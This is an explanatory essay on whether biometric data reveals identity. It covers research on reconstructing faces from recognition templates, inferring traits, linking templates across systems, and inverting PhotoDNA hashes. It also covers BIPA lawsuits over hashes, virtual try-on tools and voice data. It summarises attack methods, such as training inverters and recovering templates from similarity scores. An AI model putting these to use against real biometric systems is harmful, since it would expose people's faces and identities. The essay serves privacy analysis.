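An attacker who can run pictures through a face recognition network can train a second network to reconstruct faces from templates. The attacker collects photographs of many strangers, runs each one through the recognition network, and trains the second network on the resulting pairs of templates and photographs. If *f* is the recognition network and *g* the second one, training adjusts the weights of *g* to make g(f(x)) as close as possible to *x* for every photograph *x* in the collection. With photographs of enough people, *g* also works on templates of people who were not in the collection.

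Closeness can be measured in several ways. Comparing the two pictures pixel by pixel penalises *g* for failing to restore details, such as the lighting, that the template has mostly lost. *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates* (Mai, Cao and colleagues, 2017) was the first systematic study of inverting templates from deep networks. It got better results by running both pictures through a third, general-purpose image network and comparing its activations. Many later methods also run the reconstructed face through *f* and penalise *g* if the new template differs from the original.

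The attacker therefore needs a leaked template and some access to the network that made it. *DiffMI* (2025) defines "black-box" access as being able to submit queries without seeing the weights. With "white-box" access, the attacker can also see the network's internals. Black-box access is enough for most of the attacks below, and it is not hard to get. Mai and colleagues point out that anyone may be able to buy the vendor's software kit.

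### How researchers score a reconstruction

Researchers usually measure how often face recognition software accepts a reconstructed face as the target person, at a threshold that also accepts a fixed share of strangers. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the software matches one in a thousand pairs of strangers, so a method that generated random faces would succeed about 0.1% of the time.

The software can match a reconstructed face more easily to the photograph that produced the template than to a different photograph of the same person. The harder test shows whether the reconstruction captured the person or only one picture. Some researchers also test the reconstruction on a recognition network not used in the attack, because an image can fool one network by exploiting flaws specific to it.

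Mai and colleagues reconstructed face images from templates produced by an open-source version of FaceNet. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), the collection of web photographs on which Facebook had tested DeepFace, the network matched 95.2% of the reconstructions to the original photograph at a false-match rate of 0.1%, and 58.1% to another photograph of the same person. On a second collection, FRGC v2.0, the figures were 73.8% and 38.4%.

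Their method does worse against newer networks. Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel re-ran it on ArcFace templates in *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model* (2024). The best version succeeded 61.7% of the time on LFW and 13.2% on AgeDB, which has photographs of the same famous people at different ages. From those figures alone, an engineer could have concluded that templates were becoming safer.

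### Results with generative models

Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues showed that Arc2Face can also reconstruct faces from the templates of other networks. Arc2Face is an image generator trained on 42 million photographs to produce a face from the embeddings of one particular network. It can't use other networks' templates directly, so the researchers trained a single linear layer, a 512 by 512 matrix, to convert them. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, ArcFace accepted 95.7% of the resulting faces on LFW, 86.4% on AgeDB and all of them on MOBIO, a set of pictures taken with mobile devices. Training on 500 photographs for about a third of a second on one graphics card was enough for an 89.3% success rate on LFW.

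Other recognition networks also accepted many of the reconstructed faces. ElasticFace accepted 92.4% of the LFW faces rebuilt from ArcFace templates. RepVGG accepted only 52.5%, but it recognised just 58.1% of genuine pairs in the same collection at that threshold, so the reconstructions did nearly as well on that network as real photographs.

Some of the reconstructed faces had the wrong age or a different apparent ethnicity, and extreme poses and expressions were often lost.

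*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) uses separate generators for the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin, and another to assemble the face. For ArcFace templates on LFW, it reports 99.9% acceptance against the original photograph and 95.1% against other photographs of the same person, again at 0.1%. ElasticFace, which was not used in training, accepted 94.1% against other photographs. On AgeDB, acceptance against other photographs fell to about 33%, so a reconstruction may not match a picture taken decades earlier. In a survey, 85% of viewers thought these reconstructions looked more like the originals than those of rival methods did, but this comparison does not show how often a person's friends would recognise them.

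Another attack uses a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture step by step. In *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, Han, Li and Denzler (2026) reconstructed the faces of 1,000 people and submitted them to four recognition networks other than the one they had attacked. On average, 83.7% were accepted as matches, though at a looser false-match rate of 1%. The same attack succeeded between 68% and 84% of the time against four systems that their designers had described as privacy-preserving. Those systems mostly disguise the photograph before the network processes it and leave the template unprotected. Han and colleagues also discarded half the numbers in each template, as might happen if a company split its templates between two servers and a thief reached only one. The reconstructions still showed the general structure of the face.

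### Attacks with less access

An attacker who doesn't have a template can sometimes work it out from similarity scores. Suppose Ana's template is (0.8, 0.6, 0), as before, and the software reports how similar any submitted photograph is to it. An attacker finds three photographs whose embeddings are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their scores are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, which are the three entries of the template. Real templates have hundreds of entries, and the attacker cannot choose photographs so neatly. But *From Measurement to Mitigation* (2026) describes a 2024 method that uses 99 photographs of faces that are about as unlike each other as possible. The attacker solves a set of linear equations to get an approximate template, then runs it through an inverting network of the type Mai and colleagues designed.

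Keeping the network on a company's own servers is therefore a weak safeguard if customers can query it and see scores. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) describes an attack on systems built on commercial services such as Amazon Rekognition. For at most $100 in queries, an attacker can use the scores a paying customer receives to work out the templates of chosen photographs, correct except for an unknown rotation of the whole space. The attack was designed to find faces that pass as many different people, not to rebuild one person's face.

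Earlier inverters fail when the attacker doesn't know which network made a stolen template, with success rates of around 0.1%. *GMoE-FTI* (Shen, Xia and colleagues, October 2026), by much the same group as *LBFTI*, sorts face recognition networks into five families according to how their training arranges the templates in space. It trains one inverter per family and a small network that sets the weight given to each inverter. The method was then tested on templates from networks not used in training. For six of these, between 25% and 37% of the reconstructions matched the original photograph at a false-match rate of 0.1%, and 15% to 17% matched another photograph of the person.

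These figures are far above chance, which is surprising. Two networks trained from scratch should produce templates that are arbitrarily rotated relative to each other, and the rotation can't be determined from a single template. One possible explanation is that some of the public networks share more than a training recipe, for instance because one started from another's weights. Until a different group repeats the result on networks that certainly have nothing in common, it is only weak evidence that a thief could invert a template from an unknown commercial system.

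### Age, sex and ancestry

Predicting a trait from a template is easier than reconstructing the face. The attacker needs to train a small classifier on templates of people whose traits are known. Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Identity*, trained such classifiers for a long list of attributes, using templates from two networks. Here are some of their results, as the percentage of correct predictions.

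| Attribute | FaceNet templates | ArcFace templates |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 98.3 | 83.9 |
| Senior | 99.6 | 83.9 |
| White | 97.4 | 73.6 |
| Bushy eyebrows | 96.3 | 83.8 |
| Brown eyes | 82.1 | 64.0 |
| Child | 68.8 | 57.5 |
| Eyes open | 60.4 | 54.4 |

A score near 50 is about what guessing would give. Recognition training mostly discards whether a person's eyes were open in the picture, because that is temporary and doesn't help identify them. Templates keep sex and apparent ancestry because these are stable and help to tell people apart. The gap between the columns matters for anyone who testifies about "a face template" in general, because a person's sex can be predicted from a FaceNet template almost every time, while predictions from ArcFace templates are wrong about one time in six.

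Newer work recovers traits without a separate classifier for each one. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, fitted a linear map from face templates to the embeddings of CLIP, a general model that places pictures and text in the same space. Someone can then search a stored database by typing "a photo of a man" or "an old person" and get a ranked list of templates. The three researchers scored nine such searches for age, sex and ethnicity with a measure that reaches 1 when every correct face ranks above every wrong one. Searching the templates worked nearly as well as searching CLIP's own embeddings of the photographs. The templates scored between 0.72 and 0.77, depending on the face network, compared with 0.77 for CLIP's embeddings and about 0.28 for random ranking.

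They also passed the mapped templates to ordinary image generators. The generated faces agreed with the originals 76% to 83% of the time across seven attributes, including sex, age band, beard and glasses. Two unrelated faces agree about 60% of the time, so the improvement is real but not enormous, and recognition software would not have identified the generated and original faces as the same person.

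A face template can sometimes be used to find a famous person's name, which challenges the idea that templates are anonymous. CLIP was trained on captioned photographs of famous people, so Rubab and colleagues could compare a mapped template with a list of 500 celebrity names and pick the nearest. The right name came first for 17% of templates from two of the face networks and for more than 60% from two others, compared with 0.2% for random guessing. The method doesn't require anyone to enrol these people's templates beforehand, because the public model already links their names to their faces. It depends heavily on fame, so it poses much less risk to private individuals than to actors. In a second test, on LFW, it correctly named 95% of pictures of people with more than 50 photographs in the collection and 12% of those with just one. It also has trouble recognising that a person isn't on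 the list. When half the people were missing from the list and the researchers allowed only 1% of those to receive a name, the method correctly named about a quarter of the listed people with the best templates.

There is little evidence on whether face templates reveal health information. These experiments tested attributes that a stranger could see in a photograph, such as glasses, baldness or a beard. The closest to a symptom in *Beyond Identity* is a flushed face, which the classifier predicted correctly from ArcFace templates 55.5% of the time, close to guessing. The experiments don't establish whether a template would disclose a condition that visibly alters the face, so a company can't rely on them to claim that it would or wouldn't.

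### Matching templates from different systems

Templates from two separately trained networks cannot be compared directly. Suppose a second company's network produces the same numbers as the first company's, but shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Ana's template is (0.8, 0.6, 0) at the first company and (0, 0.8, 0.6) at the second. Ben's is (0, 0.6, 0.8) at the first and (0.8, 0, 0.6) at the second. Ana's template from the first company scores 0.48 against her own from the second and 0.64 against Ben's, so the software would match her to Ben.

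Anybody who knows the rule can undo it. Move the numbers in Ana's first template one place and she scores 1 against herself and 0.36 against Ben. Real networks don't differ by anything so tidy, but an attacker can estimate the rule by running the same photographs through both networks. If the rows of *X* are the templates from the first and the rows of *Y* those from the second, the attacker looks for the matrix *W* that minimises

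‖XW − Y‖²

which has an exact solution that a computer finds quickly. The photographs can show anyone, as long as the attacker can query both networks.

*Canonical Face Embeddings* (2021) had already found that such maps lose little accuracy for most pairs of face networks. Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, tested the idea more widely, always on people not used to fit the map. Searching one face network's templates with another's found the right person less than 1% of the time without a map and about 97% of the time on average with one. When the map was fitted on one photograph collection and used on another, the average was 95%.

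Those search figures probably overstate how well the method works. About 4,000 of the 5,749 people in LFW have only one photograph there, so a success rate above 98% is possible only if the searched templates included one made from the same photograph, or if the test left those people out. A test of whether two templates show the same person is a better guide to what a thief with two stolen databases could do. With mapped templates and a false-match rate of 1%, that test identified 64% of same-person pairs in one collection, 97% in LFW and 89% in a third.

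Retraining a network does not reliably cancel stolen templates. Bhatta and colleagues had argued that it would, because training the same network design again produces templates incompatible with the old ones, but a thief with access to both networks can fit a map between them. Linking templates across networks also changes who counts as able to identify someone. Whoever holds a shop's list of nameless templates can put names to them if they can match the list against another company's customer database, even if the two companies bought their software from different vendors.

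### Protected templates and what they cost

A website can store passwords as hashes, scrambled codes that match only if the user types exactly the same password again. Mai and colleagues explain that this doesn't work for face templates, because two photographs of one person never give exactly the same numbers, and a good hash turns a tiny difference into a completely different code. With ordinary encryption, the operator has to decrypt a template before each comparison, which exposes it and requires a key that somebody could steal.

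*Feature Fusion Methods for Indexing and Retrieval of Biometric Data* (2021) lists the three requirements that the international standard ISO/IEC 24745 sets for protecting templates. Irreversibility means that nobody can feasibly rebuild the original biometric data from the protected template and any helper data stored with it. Unlinkability means that nobody can feasibly tell whether two protected templates come from the same face. Renewability means that the operator can revoke a template and issue a new one from the same face. A survey, *Biometric Template Protection for Neural-Network-based Face Recognition Systems* (2021), adds that recognition should stay about as accurate as before, which makes the other requirements difficult to meet.

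Most protection schemes transform each template using a secret, often a different one for each user. Han and colleagues tested three schemes by training their inverter directly on protected templates. Without protection, between 67% and 98% of their reconstructions passed, depending on which of four networks checked them. PolyProtect, which combines the entries of the template using user-specific polynomials, reduced this to between 6% and 15% on three of the networks, but the fourth, a lightweight network designed for phones, still accepted 50%. SlerpFace, which rotates templates towards random noise, showed a similar pattern, with 79% passing on the phone network. MLP-Hash did worst, with between 55% and 82% still passing.

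The result for MLP-Hash is less damning than it looks, because the researchers gave every user the same secret, while the scheme is supposed to use a different one for each. They showed that the scheme fails when one secret protects the whole database, which is a useful warning to operators tempted by that simpler set-up, but they did not break the scheme as designed.

Making a template harder to read usually means discarding some of it, which reduces accuracy. A common step is to keep only the sign of each number. Applied to Ana's and Ben's templates, with zero counted as positive, this gives both of them the code 1, 1, 1, and the software can no longer tell them apart. Longer templates lose less accuracy, but they still lose some. *ISO/IEC-Compliant Match-on-Card Face Verification with Short Binary Templates* (2025) describes a system that stores 64 or 128 such signs on a smart card. The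 card answers only yes or no, so an attacker does not see the similarity scores. At a false-match rate of 0.1%, the system recognised 71% of genuine attempts with 64 signs and 66% with 128. Unprotected ArcFace templates reached 96% on LFW in tests by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues. The two tests used different photographs, and the smart-card test covered only 55 people, so the gap is only a rough indication of the accuracy lost.

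Homomorphic encryption avoids that loss in principle, because it lets a computer calculate the similarity score while the templates stay encrypted. But it is slow, and whoever holds the key can still decrypt everything. *General Framework to Evaluate Unlinkability in Biometric Template Protection Systems* (Gomez-Barrero, Galbally and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to measure how well protected templates resist linking, and covers four schemes, including homomorphic encryption. Researchers previously had no systematic measure of this, so a vendor's claim that its templates were unlinkable had no standard meaning.

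### When "cannot be reverse-engineered" would be true

For nearly every face template, nobody can recover the original photograph, because the network has discarded too much of it. But a thief who wants to get past a face check, or an investigator who wants a likeness to search with, doesn't need the original.

The claim holds in the stronger sense, that nobody can produce a recognisable face of the person, only if nobody with access to the template can also query the network that made it, see its similarity scores, or obtain pairs of templates from which to fit a map. An outsider who steals a file from a company with a truly private network may be unable to do any of these. The company itself can always run its network on as many photographs as it likes. So an operator that keeps unprotected templates can truthfully say that it has not built an inverter or does not want to, but not that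 building one is impossible.

The alternative is a protected template whose secret the operator stores elsewhere, under a scheme that has withstood attackers who train on its output. The scheme has to be tested on several recognition networks, because PolyProtect looked strong on three of the four that Han and colleagues used and poor on the other. Even a scheme that passes may leave traits readable. *FaceLinkGen* (2026) regenerated faces from the templates of systems marketed as protecting privacy, and skin colour, age and sex were still visible. To say that a template reveals nothing about a person, the operator would also have to show that a classifier trained on those templates predicts such traits no better than guessing.

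## Image hashes, virtual try-on and voice: numbers computed for another purpose

The face templates in those experiments came from networks that engineers trained to tell people apart. Companies also compute numbers from face images and voice recordings for other purposes, such as blocking a known illegal image, drawing glasses on a shopper's face or turning speech into text. Illinois residents have sued over each of these under BIPA. Some judges have asked why the company computed the numbers, and others have asked what it could do with them.

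### How PhotoDNA makes a hash

PhotoDNA, which Microsoft released in 2009, finds copies of known pictures of child sexual abuse. More than 70 companies use it, according to *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024). Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), an American body that receives reports of such pictures, keep lists of hashes. An online platform hashes each uploaded picture and checks the result against the lists, so nobody has to circulate the pictures themselves.

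Microsoft has not published the PhotoDNA algorithm, but outsiders have reconstructed it from public documents and a leaked copy of the program. The software first converts the picture to greyscale. Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026), in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*, found that the hash depends only on the sum of each pixel's red, green and blue values, so changing each pixel of a red jacket to a blue with the same sum does not change the hash.

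Next, the software shrinks the picture to a small square and lays a 6 by 6 grid over it. In each cell it measures the change in brightness between neighbouring pixels and keeps four totals: the increases from left to right, the decreases from left to right, and the same two from top to bottom. The 36 cells give 144 numbers, which the software scales to between 0 and 255. Two pictures match if the difference between their sets of numbers is small enough.

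Suppose one row of pixels in a cell has the brightnesses 10, 50 and 20. Brightness rises by 40 and then falls by 30, so the row adds 40 to one total and 30 to another. If somebody brightens the whole picture by 20, the row becomes 30, 70 and 40, and the rise and fall are the same as before. (The real arithmetic is more elaborate.)

No step detects faces. The edge of Ana's cheek against a dark wall adds to the totals in the same way as the edge of a door. If Ana moves from the left of the frame to the right, the large numbers appear in different cells and the hashes no longer match.

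### Martell v. X

Mark Martell uploaded a photograph of himself to X, formerly Twitter, and alleged in *Martell v. X Corp* that the company ran it through PhotoDNA to check for nudity and similar content. He argued that hashing any picture of a face "necessitates creating a scan of that person's facial geometry". Judge Sunil Harjani of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois dismissed the suit on two grounds on 13 June 2024, four days before the Ninth Circuit ruled for Meta in *Zellmer*.

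Martell had alleged a scan of a photograph, which BIPA excludes, and had offered no facts to support his claim about his face. Judge Harjani accepted that a hash could be a biometric identifier if PhotoDNA found the faces in a picture and stored scans of them. But he found nothing in the complaint to indicate that the hash was more than "merely a record of the photo". He contrasted the complaint with the one in Sosa v. Onfido, a 2022 case in the same court, which described software that located the faces on an identity card and in a selfie, extracted a "faceprint" from each and scored their similarity.

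The second ground is that a biometric identifier must be able to identify somebody, and Martell had not alleged that a PhotoDNA hash could. Like the Ninth Circuit, Judge Harjani relied on the ordinary meaning of "identifier". He also asked how a business could notify people and get their consent if the scan did not identify them. This argument is weaker, because X could show a notice to whoever uploads a picture without knowing who that is.

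X also invoked Section 230, a federal law that shields websites that remove objectionable material in good faith. Harjani did not dismiss on that basis. Goldman's blog post *Will Biometric Privacy Laws Undermine the Fight Against CSAM?* attributes this to the good-faith requirement, which makes the defence hard to use before the parties have produced evidence. Goldman also thought that Martell's theory made no sense technologically, and the reconstructed algorithm supports that view on whether hashing "necessarily" scans a face. Martell had leave to amend the complaint, so the ruling establishes what a plaintiff must allege about a hash, and Harjani made no findings about what a hash contains.

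### What researchers have rebuilt from hashes

Microsoft has said that a PhotoDNA hash is not reversible. To test this, the computer scientist Anish Athalye trained a network on pairs of pictures and hashes, much as an attacker would for face templates. *Inverting PhotoDNA* reports that the network reconstructed thumbnail-quality pictures from hashes, 100 pixels square, showing rough body shapes and faces.

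Hawkes, Weinert and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools*, tried to reconstruct images from four kinds of hash using two competing networks, one generating pictures and the other trained to detect fakes. They trained on only 1,000 photographs of celebrities, for about 86 hours on a graphics card from 2015. The reconstructions had many features of the originals, including hair length, face shape and some of the background. Judged by eye, PhotoDNA gave the best results. It also has the longest hash, at 1,152 bits against 256 for Meta's PDQ and 96 for Apple's NeuralHash.

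Some of that likeness comes from the training pictures. Athalye found that a network trained only on celebrity portraits draws a face whatever hash it receives. The colours don't come from the hash either, since PhotoDNA discards colour at the first step. Deryck and colleagues instead used their reconstruction of the algorithm to search mathematically for an image that fits the hash, and still recovered rough shapes. So the broad layout of the picture is in the hash itself.

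Recovering a thumbnail from a hash would not have helped Martell, because the thumbnail is a degraded copy of a photograph and BIPA excludes photographs. If a face fills the frame, the hash contains the rough layout of that face in that picture, but nobody could use it to find the same person in another picture.

The experiments matter much more to people whose intimate pictures are on a list. NCMEC's Take It Down service lets people report sexual images of themselves taken before they turned 18. The reporter's device computes a PDQ hash and sends only that. In 2023 the service received more than 48,000 reports and 89,000 hashes. At the time, it told users on its website that the pictures "cannot be reverse engineered". Hawkes and colleagues conclude that services should guard the hashes almost as carefully as the original pictures, and propose cryptographic matching that would keep the hashes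 hidden.

### How virtual try-on works

Like face recognition software, a virtual try-on tool starts by detecting a face and locating landmarks on it. Suppose it finds the pupils 120 pixels apart, at horizontal positions 200 and 320. The software then scales the glasses to that width and centres them at 260. If the customer leans closer and the distance grows to 180 pixels, the software redraws the glasses. It can do all this without comparing the face with any other.

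The coordinates are poorly suited to recognizing people because they change whenever the customer moves. Ratios of the distances between points depend less on how far away the camera is, and some early face recognition systems used them. But these ratios also change with expression and the angle of the head, and many people have similar ones.

Under BIPA, try-on tools are an easy case for plaintiffs if a judge looks only at the words "scan of face geometry", and a hard one if the judge insists on an "identifier". In the case Facebook's users brought, Judge Donato took "geometry" to mean the relative arrangement of parts. A try-on tool's list of landmark positions fits that description better than a face template does, since no entry in a template represents the nose. But the landmarks, unlike a template, almost certainly cannot pick a person out of millions.

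### Rulings on try-on tools and cameras

Only some of the judges in these cases have had to decide what the data is.

| Ruling | Technology | Outcome | Did the court decide what the data is? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daichendt v. CVS (2022) | Passport photographs | Dismissed, then allowed after the customers amended their complaint | Yes, taking the allegations as true |
| Castelaz v. Estée Lauder (2024) | Make-up try-on | Dismissed | Yes, taking the allegations as true |
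| Tibbs v. Arlo (2024) | Home security cameras | Allowed to proceed | Yes, taking the allegations as true |
| Svoboda v. Amazon (2025) | Make-up and eyewear try-on | Users may sue as a class | No |
| Clements v. Gunnar Optiks (2026) | Eyewear try-on | Dismissal reversed | No, because Gunnar did not dispute it |

In Castelaz, a federal judge in Chicago dismissed the claim because the customers had not alleged that Estée Lauder could identify them from the scans, alone or together with other information it had. The CVS customers avoided this problem by alleging that they had typed in their names and contact details.

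These two rulings conflate two meanings of "identify". A company can know whose numbers it holds because the customer filled in a form, or it can use the numbers to recognise the customer next time. A name typed at a terminal establishes the first but is not evidence of the second. If a shopper tries on lipstick and then gives a name at the checkout, the shop learns who they are from the name, not from the landmark coordinates.

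The drivers in Tibbs alleged the second kind of identification. The privacy lawyer David Oberly explains in *Scope and contours of BIPA biometric ‘identifiers’ and ‘information’* that Arlo's cameras had no full face recognition, only a "Person Detection" feature that distinguished humans from animals and let homeowners search their videos for people. Software can do that without measuring anybody's face. But the drivers alleged that the cameras mapped their faces in infrared and visible light, and that, according to Arlo's patents, such scans could identify particular people. The judge thought it "entirely possible" that the evidence would show no face scans, but let the case continue because the allegations were plausible. A patent describes what a company might build, so it is weak evidence of what its cameras did.

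The Seventh Circuit's December 2025 decision in Svoboda concerns who may sue together. The trial judge had approved a class of more than 100,000 people who used Amazon's try-on feature in Illinois on or after 7 September 2016. According to Maatman and Zmick's *Seventh Circuit Affirms Certification Of BIPA Class*, Amazon contested only whether common questions outweigh individual ones and whether a class action is the best way to handle the dispute. The court found that how the software works, how Amazon used the data and whether that broke the law were common questions that a judge could answer "in one stroke". Each member may still have to show that they were in Illinois, for instance through billing addresses or sworn statements.

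Amazon could still defeat the whole class at once if its landmarks are not biometric identifiers. The court's reasoning also fits a test based on the software better than one based on what each customer typed in. Under the second test, a shopper who gave a name might have a claim while one who browsed anonymously would not, and Amazon could argue that the question was no longer common. The court left room for such an argument by noting that certification is not permanent, as Mealey's *Class Certification Affirmed In BIPA Suit Over Amazon’s Virtual Try-On Feature* (2025) reports.

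On 10 July 2026 the same court revived a suit against Gunnar Optiks, which sells glasses meant to relieve eye strain from screens. In his opinion, on FindLaw's *Clements v. Gunnar Optiks, LLC* page, Judge Frank Easterbrook notes that Gunnar did not deny that BIPA covers information about faces. Gunnar relied on an exclusion for information that companies collect "for health care treatment" under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. Easterbrook saw three problems with this defence. First, the trial judge had assumed that the glasses work. Second, the try-on tool showed customers how the frames would look, which seems to be an aesthetic matter. Third, the exclusion probably protects only companies that comply with HIPAA, and the complaint did not show whether Gunnar does. These conclusions were not final, and Gunnar may still prove that the tool helps prescription glasses fit.

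Plaintiffs continue to get such suits past the first stage. According to Levine's *MAC Cosmetics Virtual Try-On BIPA Class Action* (2026), a judge allowed one over MAC Cosmetics' lipstick tool to go forward that year.

### Recordings, speech recognisers and voiceprints

BIPA lists voiceprints but does not define them, and three different things can come out of one spoken sentence.

A speech recording is a series of air pressure measurements, typically 16,000 a second, so three seconds contain 48,000 numbers. A loudspeaker can turn these numbers back into sound, and a friend may recognise the voice at once.

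A speech recogniser cuts a recording into short overlapping slices, about 100 a second, and measures the energy in each of perhaps 80 frequency bands in every slice. Engineers call each slice's list of measurements a feature vector. Three seconds of recording give about 300 vectors, or 24,000 numbers. A network then passes them through many layers and produces text. The activations at every layer are the recogniser's internal representation of the sentence. The recogniser's designers want the same words to produce the same text whoever speaks them.

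A voiceprint, in the engineering sense, is a list of perhaps 200 numbers that a neural network computes from a recording of any length. The network is trained to produce similar lists for two recordings of the same person. Software compares voiceprints in the same way as face templates.

### Speaker identity inside models that only transcribe

The internal representation in a speech recogniser can carry a lot of information about who is talking, even though the text doesn't depend on the speaker's identity. Srivastava, Bellet and colleagues (2019) found this in *Privacy-Preserving Adversarial Representation Learning in ASR* when they tried to recognise speakers from the encoder output of a network trained to transcribe audiobooks. The encoder is the part that converts sound into the internal representation.

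They then retrained the encoder to preserve the words while preventing a second network from identifying the speaker. Accuracy at identifying speakers from a known list fell dramatically, but the error rate did not rise when they tested whether two recordings came from the same unfamiliar person. An engineer who had run only the first test would have concluded that the representation was anonymous. The second test is closer to what a company would do with recordings of people it had never enrolled.

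How much of a speaker's identity remains depends on the layer. Li, Yuan and Lee (2019), in *What Does a Network Layer Hear?*, trained a model to turn each layer's activations back into audible speech. The voices became less distinct in deeper layers, and speaker recognition software confirmed the trend. Adi, Zeghidour and colleagues (2018), in *To Reverse the Gradient or Not*, found that deep recognisers trained on large datasets learn representations that vary little with the speaker, even without special training. These results are compatible with Srivastava's, because a dedicated classifier can still identify speakers after much of the identity information is lost. Knowing that a system does speech recognition is therefore not enough to tell whether its numbers would identify people.

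### The voice lawsuits

McDonald's was among the first companies to face this question, over an automated order-taker at its drive-throughs. In Carpenter v. McDonald's (2022), a federal judge in Chicago let the case proceed because the customer had alleged that the software extracted pitch, volume and duration, as well as age, gender and nationality, and that McDonald's used it to identify individuals. Harjani later cited this complaint as an example of what Martell's lacked. In a brief, McDonald's (2023) argued that its system did speech recognition, not speaker recognition. Those are different kinds of product, but given the experiments, the distinction is less convincing as a description of what the numbers contain.

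Natalie Delgado, an Illinois Facebook user, sued Meta in 2023 after dictating messages, sending voice messages and making calls through Messenger. In February 2024, Judge Susan Illston of the federal court in San Francisco let the main claims continue, relying on a Meta patent and the company's privacy notice, as Oberly discusses in *Takeaways from recent Meta BIPA decision*.

The parties then disputed what evidence Meta had to hand over. Meta wanted to answer only about technology that it had "set up" to analyse Illinois users' voices. In a January 2025 order in *Delgado v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, Illston refused that limit and quoted *Zellmer*, a decision Meta had won, for the principle that even if a company does not use face scans to identify people, "BIPA applies if it could". The Ninth Circuit had taken that principle from *Hazlitt v. Apple*, an Illinois case, and it became the main argument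 against Meta.

In May 2026 Illston refused Meta summary judgment, in a decision unsealed in June. *The Voiceprint You Didn't Mean to Create*, by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, summarises the reasoning. Delgado's evidence that Meta could link recordings to users through their accounts and through systems that match data by probability was enough for a trial. Illston also rejected Meta's argument that a voiceprint requires enrolment, in which a person gives a sample under their own name, but declined to say at what point a "mere voice recording" becomes a voiceprint. The firm, which advises employers, tells them that capability "triggers liability". That goes further than the ruling, which leaves a jury free to find that Meta could not identify Delgado by voice.

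According to MLex's *Meta seeks quick appeal in US case over voiceprints* (2026), Meta asked for an immediate appeal on whether a recording is a voiceprint simply because the company could convert it into a different kind of data that, combined with other data, would identify the speaker.

BIPA excludes photographs but not recordings, which helps Delgado. But the legislature wrote "voiceprint", and that word would add little if every recording held by a company with the right technology qualified. The result also seems at odds with Zellmer, because a judge bound by that decision found that an ordinary voice message might identify somebody when a face signature could not. The difference is that Meta had kept Delgado's recordings and said it had not kept Zellmer's signature.

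Zaluda v. Apple could be much larger. On 29 January 2026 Judge Michael Mullen of the Cook County Circuit Court, in Chicago, certified a class of Illinois residents who have used Siri since 19 September 2014. Maatman, Ryan and Zmick, in *Illinois State Court Grants Certification Of BIPA Class*, quote the finding that Siri's speech recogniser "automatically and uniformly computes biometric feature vectors" from everything users say to it, and that these vectors can identify a speaker. Apple estimated that between 2.6 and 3.9 million people in Illinois used Siri in that time, so damages for even one negligent violation each would come to at least $2.6 billion.

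Apple objected that people activate Siri in different ways and that its speech recognition had changed over the years. Mullen answered that the process worked the same way for everyone, which made it a question for the whole class. As in Svoboda, the court did not have to decide whether the numbers are biometric identifiers. If "feature vectors" has its usual engineering meaning, the claim that they can identify a speaker is true but does not prove much. Speaker recognition systems have long started from the same kind of numbers, computed for each slice of audio, so a second program could compute a voiceprint from them, as it could from the recording.

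Transcription services face similar claims. In August 2026 a federal judge in California let claims over the collection of biometric voice data proceed against Otter.ai, whose software takes notes in online meetings, according to Mealey's *Some Claims Dismissed In Class Action Case Against Otter.ai Over Privacy Concerns* (2026).

Meta won a voiceprint case in September 2026 because the plaintiff had consented to its use of his data, so whether it had made a voiceprint did not matter. MediaPost's *Meta Defeats Privacy Suit Over 'Voiceprints'* (2026) reports that the plaintiff, a Californian, had sued over Messenger under an anti-hacking law. According to Law360's *Meta Beats Proposed Privacy Class Action Over 'Voiceprints'*, the judge found that he had given this consent when he opened an account. The same defence would be harder to use under BIPA, which has stricter consent rules.

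Meta also faces a BIPA complaint over voiceprints, which the law firm Loevy & Loevy filed in May 2026. Loevy's *Meta BIPA Complaint* (2026) stresses that Meta knew about the Act from the Tag Suggestions settlement, which could support the higher damages for reckless violations.

Suits over voices used to train AI models have mostly relied on laws other than biometric privacy statutes. In Lehrman v. Lovo, two voice actors allege that a company selling synthetic speech cloned their voices from recordings they had made for freelance jobs. In July 2025 a federal judge in New York let them pursue claims under state laws on the commercial use of a person's voice and on deceptive business practices. The ruling did not depend on whether the software contains a voiceprint. The argument that it does would be stronger than for a speech recogniser, because a system that can imitate a particular person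 must represent what distinguishes that person's voice.

### Purpose and capability

Parts of BIPA depend on purpose. The exclusion that Gunnar relied on, for example, covers information collected "for" treatment. But judges who read a requirement into the word "identifier" generally require that the data be able to identify someone. The Martell opinion shifts between purpose and ability. Harjani first wrote that a plaintiff must allege that the data "can be used" to identify someone, but a page later faulted the plaintiff for not alleging that PhotoDNA "uses" facial geometry to do so.

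A test based on purpose would put PhotoDNA hashes, try-on landmarks and Siri's feature vectors outside the Act, because nobody computed them to recognise a person. A test based on capability would distinguish between them, because a hash cannot find Ana in a new photograph, landmarks would do it badly, and a speech recogniser's activations might recognise her voice quite well. The capability test fits the experiments better, and it stops a company from justifying keeping numbers that identify people by saying it made them for something else.

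But a test based on capability needs a limit. Illston's discovery order covered technology that Meta had but was not using on Illinois users' voices. If the test also included software that Meta could buy, any clear recording in any company's files would count as a voiceprint. Even the narrower test creates a problem for a company that stores voice messages for two years and then builds its first speaker recognition system. The old messages become voiceprints on the day the system works, but section 15(b) required the company to get consent before it collected them.

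## Apple and Samsung photo apps: who holds a template made on the user's phone

Facebook created face templates on its own servers, so it had little basis for denying that it possessed the ones it kept. Apple and Samsung phones create templates on the device, in a preinstalled photo app. BIPA regulates companies that possess, collect, capture or otherwise obtain biometric data, and both manufacturers argue that they do none of these things when the templates are stored on a customer's phone. Samsung won with that argument in the Seventh Circuit in August 2026. In September, Apple, whose app also copies some templates to its servers, failed to avoid a trial.

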